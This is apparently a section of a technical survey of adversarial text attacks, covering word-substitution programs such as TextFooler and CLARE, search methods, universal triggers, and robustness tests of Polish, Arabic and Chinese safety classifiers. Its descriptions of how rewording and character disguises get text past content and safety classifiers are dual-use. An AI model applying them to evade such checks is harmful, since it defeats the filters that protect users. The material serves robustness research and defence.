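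A tester can rank words using a classifier other than the target. Chrabąszcz and colleagues computed SHAP scores on a small Polish classifier, edited the words it ranked highest, and tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the edited texts. Typos changed 35% of the correct answers that one of them, Mistral 7B, gave about whether a message was cyberbullying, but only 3% of those it gave about the sentiment of medical and hotel reviews. This method needs no queries to the target until the edited texts are ready, but the ranking may miss words that matter only to the target.

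### Character edits as candidates

Once a program has picked a word, the simplest replacements are misspellings. Gao and colleagues used four kinds, which turn "Team" into "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". A classifier with a fixed vocabulary treats nearly all of these as the same "unknown" token, so the kinds did about equally well in their tests, apart from swaps such as "Taem", which use two steps of edit distance instead of one.

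TextBugger generates five candidates for each word and keeps the one that lowers the true label's probability the most. For "foolish" they are:

- "f oolish", with a space inserted
- "folish", with a letter deleted
- "fooilsh", with two neighbouring letters swapped
- "fo0lish", with a look-alike character (or one from a neighbouring key)
- "silly", one of the five nearest words in a word-embedding space

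When the program deletes or swaps letters, it leaves the first and last letters of the word in place, because people can usually still read the result. After each edit, it also checks that the text is still similar enough to the original, and stops if it is not.

In 2018, Li, Ji and colleagues tested TextBugger on ten sentiment services and models, many of them commercial. On long film reviews, its success rate was 100% against Amazon's and Microsoft's services, compared with 68.1% and 56.3% for DeepWordBug. Against Google's service, TextBugger reached 70.1% and DeepWordBug 43.6%. TextBugger also changed fewer words, 1.2% for Amazon's service compared with DeepWordBug's fixed 10%. The researchers attribute this difference to how the programs choose a misspelling. TextBugger picks the most effective one, while DeepWordBug picks one at random.

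In one case, TextBugger replaced "no" with "No". The capital letter lowered a network's confidence, probably because the network had learned separate vectors for the two spellings. A developer could fix this fault by converting all text to lower case.

Misspellings alone had become less effective against BERT-type classifiers by 2025, though they still worked on many texts. Fazla and colleagues report that in five misinformation tasks, DeepWordBug, which misspells words, changed BERT's label for 23% to 53% of texts. BERT-Attack, which replaces words with suggestions from a language model, changed it for 44% to 96%. BERT splits a misspelled word into fragments, which can keep some of the word's influence on the label.

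### Neighbours in a word-embedding space

TextFooler replaces whole words with synonyms. Ordinary word vectors often place opposites close together as well as synonyms, so it uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. For each word, it takes up to 50 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when the directions are the same.

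The program then removes candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses a second network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the old and new versions into vectors. It discards candidates that make the two vectors too dissimilar. If any of the remaining candidates change the label, the program picks the one among them that keeps the text most similar and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the true label's probability the most and moves to the next word in the ranking.

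The check on the whole text removes some very bad synonyms. In a film review that described faces as "very expressive", TextFooler without the check changed the phrase to "very diction". The check made it choose "affective" instead, which is still odd. Removing the check also made the attack stronger, lowering BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 6.2% instead of 11.5%.

The rules for which replacements are allowed can matter more than how a program chooses which words to change. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to replace at most two words in a film review, requiring each new word to have a similarity above 0.8 to the original and the same part of speech. They found adversarial examples for only 41 reviews, 2% of those that a convolutional network had classified correctly. TextFooler, which has looser rules, lowered the same type of network's accuracy on another set of film reviews from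 78.0% to 2.8% by changing about 14% of the words, or three in an average review.

TextFooler's main weakness is that it looks up a word's neighbours without regard to the sentence. In an example from Jin and colleagues, it replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". The words can be close in meaning when a document shows that something is true, but not when a man shows somebody money.

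### Words proposed by a masked language model

A masked language model is a network trained to fill in hidden words from the words around them. BERT was one of the first well-known examples. Since the model sees the rest of the sentence, its suggestions usually fit the grammar and the subject. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, used a model of this kind in a program called CLARE, which has three actions:

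| Action | What the program does at token i | Example | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Hides token i behind a mask and fills it | "is fantastic" to "is amazing" | 0 |
| Insert | Adds a mask after token i and fills it | "I recommend" to "I highly recommend" | +1 |
| Merge | Hides tokens i and i + 1 behind one mask and fills it | "New York" to "York" | −1 |

Merge deletes one of the two hidden tokens when the model fills the mask with the other. In a news report about a government's "cybersecurity chief", the suggestions for the merged mask included "chief", which deletes "cybersecurity", and "consultant", which shortens the text but also changes the job. CLARE merges only within noun phrases, because Li, Zhang and colleagues found that this produced more grammatical text. The program therefore cannot delete an adverb such as "truly" from "truly excellent".

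For each action, CLARE considers only tokens that pass two thresholds. The masked language model must give the token a probability above k, so that it fits the context. The edited text must also have a similarity above ℓ to the original, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder on the words around the edit. Higher thresholds give more natural texts but fewer successes. From the tokens that pass both, CLARE picks the one that makes the classifier give the true label the lowest probability.

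Suppose CLARE masks "excellent" in the sentence about the thin plot. The language model is likely to suggest "superb", "brilliant" and "terrible", since all three fit the grammar. The similarity threshold should remove "terrible", though such measures don't always catch opposites. If "brilliant" has a weight of +1.3 in the invented classifier, it leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.67, while "superb" lowers it to 0.45. CLARE would choose "superb", which changes the label.

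A text of n tokens has 3n possible actions, or 3n − 1 if we leave out merging the last token, which has no token after it. The sentence about the thin plot has ten tokens, so it has about 30 actions. An action's score is the negative of the probability the classifier gives the true label after that action, so the action that lowers this probability the most scores highest. CLARE keeps only the highest-scoring action at each position, which stops it from editing the same position repeatedly. It then applies these actions from highest score to lowest until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

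CLARE thus chooses the position and the candidate together. A leave-one-out score may rank a word first even if no acceptable substitute for it has any effect. CLARE avoids this by scoring each position by the best edit it can make there. It needs many queries because it has to try every candidate for every action. If 20 tokens pass the thresholds each time, a 100-token text takes about 6,000 queries before the first edit. TextFooler averaged 827 queries for restaurant reviews of about 150 words. CLARE also scores all the actions on the original text, so the remaining scores may be out of date after the first edit.

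### CLARE's results against BERT

In 2020, Li, Zhang and colleagues compared CLARE with three other programs on BERT classifiers. These included BERT-Attack, which also uses a masked language model but only replaces tokens, and TextFooler with a fluency filter, which keeps only the 20% of candidates to which GPT-2, a small language model, assigns the highest probability in context. The tests used 1,000 restaurant reviews from Yelp, each with one of two sentiment labels, and 1,000 news reports from AG News, each with one of four topic labels. The classifiers' original accuracy was about 95%.

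| Program | Success rate, Yelp | Success rate, AG News | Tokens changed, Yelp | Tokens changed, AG News | Perplexity, Yelp | Perplexity, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0% | 56.1% | 16.6% | 23.3% | 163 | 331 |
| TextFooler with fluency filter | 34.0% | 23.1% | 17.4% | 21.9% | 90 | 145 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 63.4% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 91 | 91 |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 79.1% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 84 | 86 |

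Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower values usually mean more fluent text. The original texts had a perplexity of 52 on Yelp and 63 on AG News, lower than any of the edited versions.

The fluency filter cut TextFooler's success rate by more than half on both datasets. Much of its success had therefore depended on awkward wording, although the filter is strict, discarding four candidates in five. CLARE's advantage over plain TextFooler is small on Yelp and large on AG News. News topics depend heavily on nouns, including names and technical terms, and 64% of CLARE's replacements on AG News were nouns. TextFooler could not replace "cybersecurity" because its vocabulary did not contain the word.

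Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. In their own tests, Jin and colleagues lowered BERT's accuracy on Yelp from 97.0% to 6.6%, which is a success rate of 93%, not 77%. Li, Zhang and colleagues used only texts of up to 100 tokens and kept the punctuation. They observed that removing punctuation, as in the earlier tests, makes a classifier easier to fool.

On AG News, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of texts when it could use Insert, Replace and Merge. The rate fell to 68.1% with only Insert, 66.7% with only Replace and 47.2% with only Merge. Removing the similarity threshold raised the full version's success rate to 82.4%. Removing the language model's threshold instead raised it to 95.7%, but perplexity nearly doubled to 163. A high success rate can therefore simply result from loose thresholds for candidates.

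A later program by Fazla and colleagues did without the similarity threshold. It took suggestions from a masked language model, could also delete words, and kept whatever changed the classifier's output most. It succeeded on 97% of texts across five misinformation tasks, even though one of the three classifiers had been trained on adversarial examples. The program inserted the word "facts" 559 times and "advertisement" 488 times. It had apparently found words that the classifiers associate with reliable and unreliable text, much as Liang and colleagues did with their lists of phrases, but it used them whether or not they made sense. In one edited sentence, the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being pants". Human judges decided that only 7% of a sample had kept the original meaning, though nearly all of that sample came from attacks on the classifier trained on adversarial examples,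 which needed heavier edits.

Human judges preferred CLARE's versions to TextFooler's. Li, Zhang and colleagues took 300 AG News texts on which both programs had succeeded and collected five judgements for each comparison. Judges rated CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original in 56% of the judgements and TextFooler's in 16%, and were neutral in the rest. The figures for fluency and grammar were 42% for CLARE and 9% for TextFooler.

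The judges also assigned topics to the edited texts. Their choice matched the original label for 68.0% of CLARE's texts and 70.1% of TextFooler's, a difference within the margin of error. Agreement was only 71% for unedited texts, because topics such as business and technology overlap, so the edits made little difference. Because people disagreed with the labels of nearly three in ten unedited texts, some of the "failures" that these programs found may be cases where the classifier's new answer was as reasonable as the old one.

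## Searching for failing cases in bulk

A program that edits thousands of seed texts can't try every possible edit on each one, so it has to search. TextFooler, CLARE and similar programs each combine a way of searching with their own kinds of edit and their own limits on what an edit may change, so it is hard to know why one finds more failing cases than another. To address this, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) built *TextAttack*, a toolkit that splits such programs into four parts that a tester can swap separately.

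### The four parts of a search

| Part | What it does | In TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Decides whether the classifier's output counts as a success | Any wrong label |
| Constraints | Reject edited texts that stray too far from the seed | Similar word vectors, same part of speech, similar text as a whole |
| Transformation | Produces candidate edits | Nearest neighbours of a word in an embedding space |
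| Search method | Chooses which candidates to query and which to keep | One word at a time, most important word first |

Changing one part gives a different test. For example, setting the goal to a particular wrong label limits the same search to errors of that kind. The word-removal experiments of Feng and colleagues also fit the scheme. Their transformation is deletion, they have no constraints on meaning, and their goal is a shorter text with the same label. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published methods from these parts, and half of those methods use the same search method as TextFooler.

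The toolkit also stores the classifier's output for every text it has already tried. A search often reaches the same text by several routes, and storing the outputs made one genetic algorithm five times as fast.

### How fast the space grows

Suppose the constraints let a program change ten words in a review, and each word has five acceptable replacements. Each word then has six options, including leaving it unchanged, so there are 6^10 = 60,466,176 versions of the review, counting the original. For W words with T replacements each, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the number of edited versions as (T + 1)^W − 1. Testing them all at 1,000 queries a second would take about 17 hours for ten changeable words and more than 100,000 years for 20.

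Search methods differ in how much of this space they cover. Greedy search by word importance uses the fewest queries. In the ten-word example, it uses 11 queries to rank the words by deletion, then tries the five replacements for each word in turn and keeps the best, for at most 61 queries in total.

A full greedy search skips the ranking and tries all 50 single replacements, keeps the best one, then tries the 45 replacements for the remaining nine words, and so on, for at most 275 queries. The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length, rather than in proportion to the length as in the ranked search.

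Beam search works like the full greedy search but keeps several of the best texts after each round. If it keeps eight (a beam width of 8), the example takes up to 1,850 queries. A genetic algorithm keeps a larger population of edited texts. It combines pairs of them, choosing the more successful texts more often, and adds random changes. With the settings Yoo and colleagues used, 60 texts and up to 20 rounds, it could take about 6,000 queries. Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population, but moves each text towards both its own best version so far and the best text found by the whole population.

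Larger searches are worthwhile only if edits interact. In a linear classifier they don't, so greedy search already finds the best combination, provided that the constraints apply to each word separately. Edits can interact in a neural network. Suppose edit A lowers the probability of the true label from 0.71 to 0.60 and edit B lowers it only to 0.65, but following B with C changes the predicted label and no edit that follows A does. A greedy search chooses A and fails, while a beam search that keeps two texts still has B available and can then try C.

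### Success rates and query costs

Yoo and colleagues compared the search methods with everything else held constant. They ran every method under fairly strict similarity constraints with each of three sources of replacement words: neighbours in an embedding space adjusted for synonyms, and two dictionaries of word meanings, HowNet and WordNet. The results below are for a BERT classifier on Yelp restaurant reviews, with the average number of queries per success in brackets.

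| Search method | Embedding neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Full greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
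| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

The source of replacements and its constraints affected the success rate much more than the search method did. With the deletion ranking, changing from embedding neighbours to HowNet raised the success rate from 34% to 92%. Changing the search method within any column had a much smaller effect.

The genetic algorithm found fewer failing cases than the full greedy search in all three columns and used several times as many queries. This is probably because it picks words at random, and most words in a long review have little influence on the label, which would also explain why it roughly matched beam search on short texts. Particle swarm had the highest success rates, but across all the experiments it was only about 1% more successful than beam search and made roughly six times as many queries.

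Yoo and colleagues recommend the ranked greedy search for long texts and beam search for texts of a sentence or two. On very short texts, the ranking can use more queries than it saves, because it requires a query for every word before the first edit. For SNLI sentence pairs with embedding neighbours, the deletion ranking needed 22 queries per success, compared with 7 for the full greedy search.

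On the Yelp reviews with embedding neighbours, beam search also changed fewer words than the deletion ranking (3.2% on average, compared with 6.9%) and produced less awkward text. This may make the extra queries worthwhile for a developer who plans to read the failing cases.

Later work has tried to make the population methods faster. *LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) modifies particle swarm search by making occasional long jumps at the start, which spreads the first texts more widely, and by adding a greedy step whenever a round ends without a success. Across three classifiers and three datasets, its average success rate was 79.1%, against 73.0% for the next best method. It also took 2 to 148 fewer seconds per text than the other population methods. However, LEAP takes its synonyms from WordNet, while the earlier particle swarm method was designed around HowNet, so part of the difference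 may come from the replacement words rather than the search.

### GAversary

A genetic algorithm can do better if its random changes are well chosen. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents one called GAversary, which needs only the classifier's scores and so works with black-box access.

GAversary stores each candidate as a list of replacements instead of a full text. For "green grapes are very tasty", one candidate might be "replace word 2 with *apples* and word 4 with *highly*". The first generation has 60 candidates, and the program makes each by applying the mutation step to the seed text five times. It then repeats three steps:

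1. **Selection.** The program favours candidates for which the true label's score is closest to falling below the other label's.
2. **Crossover.** It combines two candidates into a new one, copying each of their replacements with a probability of one half. If both parents replace the same word, it picks one of the two replacements.
3. **Mutation.** It picks a word at random, hides it, and uses up to four words on each side to estimate what kind of word belongs there. It takes the nearest words in an embedding space and keeps the one that moves the classifier's output furthest towards the wrong label.

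The search ends when a candidate changes the label or the program reaches a set number of generations. Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with two other programs: BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, and A2T, which uses gradients to rank the words. They reported each classifier's accuracy after the edits.

| Classifier and texts | No edits | A2T | BAE | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
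| Convolutional network, film reviews | 76.8% | 44.3% | 27.6% | 5.8% |
| BERT, film reviews | 84.2% | 59.8% | 36.5% | 19.5% |
| BERT, news topics | 95.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

The first row is GAversary's best result, against an older type of network that was already wrong on almost a quarter of the reviews. On news topics, GAversary changed fewer than a quarter of BERT's correct predictions.

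GAversary was also less constrained than its competitors, with no limits on part of speech or similarity to the original text. In the best case it changed 21% of the words, compared with 13% for BAE, partly because of its design. The film reviews average 20 words, so 21% is about four words, and each candidate in the first generation already has up to five replacements. The selection step doesn't favor candidates with fewer changes. Singh and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for each replacement, which would make the comparison fairer.

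The number of queries was modest, at 92 per review for the convolutional network and 133 for BERT, compared with about 60 for BAE. The number of generations this represents is unclear, because the paper gives a population of 60 in its description but 20 in its table of settings.

The edits vary in quality. In one list of a film's emotional effects, GAversary changed "tears" to "crying", which keeps the meaning, while BAE changed it to "greed". But GAversary also turned "over the screen" into "over per screen". All three programs sometimes replaced names, such as by swapping Melbourne for another Australian city, because cities appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors.

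### Changing a single word

Many of the failing cases that these programs find need only one edit. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) ran three of the programs against a BERT classifier of film reviews. Just one word had been changed in 49% of the failing cases found by TextFooler, 66% of those found by CLARE and 67% of those found by BAE. The same words also kept reappearing. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly changed a classifier's label for news stories from business to technology.

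If a few words can change many predictions, a tester can find those words once and reuse them. Xu and colleagues defined two measures for this. A word's κ (kappa) is the share of correctly classified texts whose predicted label can be changed by replacing one word in the text with that word. A classifier's ρ (rho) is the share of all pairs of a text and a word for which no such replacement changes the label.

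In a hypothetical case with four texts and a vocabulary of three words, "online" can change the label of three texts, "market" of one and "the" of none, so their κ values are 75%, 25% and 0%. Eight of the 12 word-text pairs do not allow a label change, so ρ is 67%. In general, ρ is 1 minus the average κ.

Real vocabularies are much larger. BERT's has about 30,000 words, so a 30-word text has 900,000 possible single replacements. Xu and colleagues computed the exact values for two BERT classifiers, which took 197 hours on one graphics processor for news topics and 115 for film reviews. ρ was 90.9% for news and 83.8% for reviews. Of the words in the vocabulary, 95% could each change the label of at least 6.5% of the news texts and 12.4% of the reviews. For words in the top 0.1%, the figures were as high as 38.7% and 49.4%.

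According to the MIT news article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025), that top 0.1% of words could account for almost half of all label changes in some applications. The article seems to misread the paper, in which 49.4% is the share of reviews whose label such a word can change. The average word can change the label of 16.2% of the reviews, so 0.1% of the vocabulary could not produce even 1% of all the changes.

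These measures count any change of label, including correct ones. If "terrible" replaces "great" in a review, a good classifier should change its answer, but doing so lowers ρ. A perfect classifier would therefore score below 100%, so ρ is more useful for comparing classifiers on the same task than as an absolute grade.

Computing ρ exactly is too slow for routine testing, so Xu and colleagues also devised an estimate. Their program hides one word of a text at a time and uses the gradient at the gap to predict how each word in the vocabulary would affect the true label's probability. As in HotFlip's similar estimate, one calculation per position covers all 30,000 words. The program then queries the classifier with the most promising replacements until a set number in a row fail to change the label. Next, with the same stopping rule, it tries words that have already changed the classifier's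 output on many other texts with the same true label. The program can miss some label changes but counts only those it has confirmed, so its estimate of ρ is never below the true value.

### SP-Attack and SP-Defense

The search program, SP-Attack, takes the 50 words with the highest estimated κ and can put each one at any position in a new text, which gives 2,150 possible versions of a 43-word news report. It tests these in random order until it finds 50 that change the label or runs out, then picks the label-changing version that best combines similarity to the original with fluency.

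SP-Attack, which changes only one word, made BERT misclassify 82.7% of the news texts and 93.5% of the film reviews that it had originally classified correctly. CLARE, which may change several words, managed 84.4% and 90.0%. People who checked samples judged that SP-Attack's edits had kept the original label in 87% of the news texts and 93% of the reviews, compared with 82% and 83% for CLARE. Changing one word therefore found about as many failures, and a larger share of them appeared to be valid. Preparing the list of words requires white-box access to compute gradients, but anyone who has the list can then use it without that access.

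In SP-Defense, Xu and colleagues retrained the classifiers on a mixture of original texts and texts with one word replaced. In half of each training batch, the program used gradients to choose the most harmful replacement it could find. SP-Attack's success rate against BERT fell from 82.7% to 33.7% on news and from 93.5% to 61.8% on film reviews, with little change in ordinary accuracy. Retraining with random replacements lowered the success rates less, to 66.2% and 84.2%. The defence did not always work. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the success rate on film reviews stayed at about 73%. Where the defence worked, it usually also helped against programs that change several words.

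The work appeared in the journal *Expert Systems* in July 2025. MIT gives the example of a bank that wants a classifier to check a chatbot's replies for financial advice before customers see them. The bank would need to know how easily a reworded reply could get past the check.

### Edits that work on many texts

A tester can also search once for a universal edit, which causes errors across a whole dataset, and then apply it to new texts without querying the classifier to choose an edit for each one.

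A trigger is a short phrase that is placed at the start of every text to push a classifier's predictions towards a chosen wrong label. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that Wallace and colleagues published in 2019. The program starts with an arbitrary phrase and uses gradients, averaged over many texts, to find replacement words that push the predictions towards that label. It updates the phrase word by word until the phrase stops improving.

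Arockiaraj and colleagues tested three-word triggers on a sentiment classifier that labelled 91% of positive film reviews correctly. Putting "bad bad bad" in front of the reviews lowered accuracy to 38%. A random search over the vocabulary found a phrase that lowered it to 11%, and the gradient search reached 9% with "sucks lifeless lifeless". When they also required triggers to be fluent and have a plausible sequence of parts of speech, they got phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and accuracy fell as low as 4%.

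These results are less alarming than they look, because a reader might also hesitate over the label of a review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and then praises the film. An earlier trigger from Wallace and colleagues, "zoning tapping fiennes", is better evidence of a fault because it expresses no opinion and still turned positive predictions negative. Requiring natural phrases made the triggers easier to read but pushed the search towards words that change a review's meaning.

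Universal edits can also be rules about letters. Li, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification*, searched for lists of rules such as "find *i* followed by *l* and insert *a* after them", which turns "film" into "filam". A program goes through the list in order, applies each rule that matches, and stops after five edits. The program doesn't query the classifier, so it is as likely to edit unimportant words as important ones.

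Their search kept a population of single rules and repeatedly combined random selections of them into lists. It then discarded rules that rarely matched anything or rarely appeared in a successful list. The best list made a convolutional network misclassify 38.67% of film reviews, while lists from a random search reached 9.29%. The rate was just over 20% against a second network. They seem to have scored the lists on the same reviews they used in the search, so the rates on new reviews could be lower.

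Even 20% would be a lot for five or fewer typos chosen without regard to the text's content. A search tailored to each text usually finds more failures, but a universal edit is easier for the developer to act on. If a single phrase or letter pattern causes hundreds of errors, the developer has one cause to investigate instead of hundreds of unrelated ones.

### Comparing success rates between papers

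As the CLARE comparison showed, the same program can have different success rates in different papers. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on AG News is 56% in that comparison, 65% in Xu and colleagues' tests and 87% in Jin and colleagues' own tests. For BAE against BERT on film reviews, Xu and colleagues report 41%, while the accuracies in the GAversary paper imply 57%.

Several choices can produce such differences:

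- **Constraints.** Xu and colleagues count a success only if the edited text is sufficiently similar to the original. Other papers use different thresholds or a different measure of similarity.
- **Query budget.** On reviews, Yoo and colleagues found that the ranked searches were ahead when each text was allowed few queries, but the full greedy and beam searches overtook them with a larger allowance. A comparison at a single budget can therefore favour either kind.
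- **Classifier.** With the same ranked search and embedding neighbours, the success rate on Yelp was 34% against BERT and 49% against a recurrent network. Two BERT classifiers can also differ if their developers trained them differently.
- **Choice of texts.** Papers use different samples, and some leave out long texts. A longer text gives the search more words to try.
- **Reporting.** Some papers give the success rate and others the accuracy that remains. The second figure includes texts that the classifier already got wrong, so a weak classifier looks more vulnerable than it is.

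Papers that introduce a new search method often change the constraints as well. For example, Yoo and colleagues point out that Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with an earlier genetic algorithm, although the two programs filtered their candidates differently. Such a comparison can show which complete program found more failures, but not which search method was better. A fair test of a search method keeps the other three parts the same and reports the number of queries as well as the successes.

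A published success rate is therefore a poor guide to how a developer's own classifier will do. Developers can learn more by running the same program with the same settings on two versions of their classifier and comparing the results.

### Random and fixed edits

Without searching for failures, some tests apply a fixed list of edits, or edits at random positions, and record how the classifier's accuracy changes. These tests estimate how often ordinary noise causes errors. A search is a way to find out whether any permitted edit causes an error, which is closer to what an attacker would want to know.

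Testing one random edit per text and searching through many edits can give very different error rates for the same classifier. Suppose 1% of the permitted edits to each text would change its label. A test with one random edit per text will find errors in about 1% of the texts. A program that tries 300 random edits per text will find at least one error in about 95% of them, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. Users who make occasional typos would find this classifier reliable, but an attacker who can try hundreds of edits could make it fail on almost every text.

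The spam-filter test by Hummel and colleagues, described earlier, used preset edits of this kind. Most of them shifted the DistilBERT classifier's confidence only slightly, but replacing some letters with digits in a spam message the filter had missed raised its spam probability from near 0 to nearly 1. A preprocessing step meant to undo such edits made the filter miss the message again.

### Noise in Polish and Arabic

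In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) used random noise to test classifiers that decide whether a Polish text written to or by a chatbot is safe. They made between 1 and 20 random changes to each of 900 texts, including typos, missing accents and errors typical of scanning. They scored the classifiers with macro F1, which gives equal weight to the safe and unsafe classes. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that calls every text unsafe scores 0.438 on this set.

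| Classifier | Original texts | With random changes |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on the project's own Polish data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| Llama Guard 3, further trained on Polish data | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.690 | 0.703 |

On the noisy texts, the score of HerBERT, a small Polish relative of BERT, barely dropped, while GPT-4.1 fell most of the way to the score of a classifier that always answers "unsafe", so the larger model was not more robust here. More training data didn't always help either. When Krasnodębska and colleagues added two further sets, at least one of them machine-translated, HerBERT's score rose slightly to 0.935 on the original texts but fell to 0.879 on the noisy ones.

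The same edit can harm one classifier far more than another. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, inserted diacritics, small marks for vowels, into Arabic tweets. The classifiers had been trained on tweets without them. The accuracy of one sentiment classifier, AraBERT, fell from 94% to 2%, while that of another, MARBERT, fell only from 99% to 94%. Three others were in between.

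Alajmi and colleagues did not rank the characters by importance, but they produced separate edited texts for each classifier, so the edits were more than random noise. Diacritics can also change which word a reader sees, and some of the edited tweets may have lost their meaning. Even so, the fall to 2% suggests a basic weakness in how AraBERT handles diacritics. Removing them before classification might fix much of the problem.

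MARBERT was not robust in general. Its accuracy dropped to 14%, the largest drop of the five, when a language model paraphrased the tweets. But the paraphrases changed most of the text and had low automatic similarity scores, so it is hard to say how many of those failures are valid.

### Chinese characters written in unusual ways

The best-controlled of these recent tests is *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It tested 12 language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on sorting Chinese texts into four classes: hostile to a group, abusive towards a person, harmless, or unclear without more context. The researchers rewrote some characters either as their visible components or with similar-looking symbols from other scripts, then compared each model's answers to the altered and normal versions of the same text.

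Two people could identify 99% of the altered characters even without context, so the texts should have stayed readable. Across 176,916 comparisons, the models' accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points. The share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 points, and their false alarm rate rose by 4.7 points.

Individual decisions changed much more than the average accuracy did. After the rewriting, the models still got right only 75.7% of the texts they had classified correctly before. In a smaller, balanced part of the benchmark, they were right about 65% of the time on the original texts. If that rate is typical, they lost about 16 points of accuracy on texts they had previously got right and gained about 11 points on texts they had previously got wrong. A test that reports only accuracy before and after would show the net loss of 5 points and miss most of this instability. Some of the instability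 may come from the labels, since two annotators often disagreed about the class of a text before settling their differences.

Wang and colleagues also marked the words that matter most to the label, such as an insult or the name of a group, and altered either those words, the rest of the text, or both. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points when they altered the important words, 2.1 for the rest of the text, and 8.5 for both. People chose the important words, and the program did not query the models to find the most damaging edits, so a search that used the models' outputs would probably reduce accuracy more.

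Telling the models to expect disguised characters helped only a little. With symbols from other scripts, the share of correct decisions they kept rose from 76.2% to 77.6%. Showing the text as an image raised it to 80.7%, presumably because the symbols still look like the characters they replace. For characters split into components, the models kept fewer correct decisions with an image (78.1%) than when they received the same texts as ordinary characters (83.6%).

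## When a misclassified edit counts as a failure

A program that edits seed texts can't determine the correct label of the texts it produces, so it copies the seed's label and counts any other prediction as an error. This assumes that the edit doesn't change the correct label. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) states that an edit must not change the "should-be" output, since otherwise the correct answer changes along with the prediction. Few of the methods it covers took this into account.

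A false alarm occurs when an edit changes the text's correct label, the classifier gives the new label, and the tester records a failure. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, asked people to review test cases that four programs had generated for sentiment, sentence-pair and duplicate-question tasks, and found that 44% were false alarms.

### Four hard cases

Replacing a word with a near-synonym can change a review's verdict. "A simple, honest film" is praise, but "a simplistic, honest film" is at best a mixed verdict, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right. Programs that edit text also make much cruder swaps. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a particle swarm search changed "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork" and left the label as "negative".

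Deleting "not" from "I do not like the movie" changes the correct label from negative to positive. A tester who keeps the old label will record a failure if the classifier correctly predicts "positive" and miss the error if it still predicts "negative". *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) deals with attacks that exploit classifiers' failure to change their prediction when the correct label changes. Contrast sets also test for this failure.

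Inserting an invented fact, as Liang and colleagues did, can leave a text's topic unchanged but turn the text into misinformation. Changing "British" to "Welsh" also rarely affects the topic. But in a sentence-pair task, one program changed "British action wouldn't have mattered" to "Welsh action wouldn't have mattered". The sentence then no longer contradicted its partner, which said that British action would have made a big difference. An edit's validity therefore depends on the task, and edits that are safe for one classifier may not be safe for another.

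Misspellings are the easiest of these cases to label. Readers easily understand "takke these great leaps of faith", so the original label still applies even though the edit is obvious. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) use this example in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* to argue against automatic fluency filters, which might discard text that real users could easily have typed.

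### Label, meaning, grammar and suspicion

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the requirements that researchers set for an edited text into four groups: meaning, grammar, edit distance and not arousing suspicion. A program can compute edit distance directly, but the other three need judgement, as does the label itself. A text can meet some of these four requirements and fail others.

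| Requirement | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Same label | "why" to "wherefore", where the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English |
| Same meaning | "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", in a review that is still plainly negative |
| Grammaticality | "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick" |
| Not looking altered | "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction" |

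*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) includes a film review in which TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest". The reviewer was amazed that big-name stars had agreed to appear in such a film. The replacement changed the classifier's label to positive, but human judges still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score. Although the two words have nearly opposite meanings, the rest of the sentence still shows that the reviewer disliked the film.

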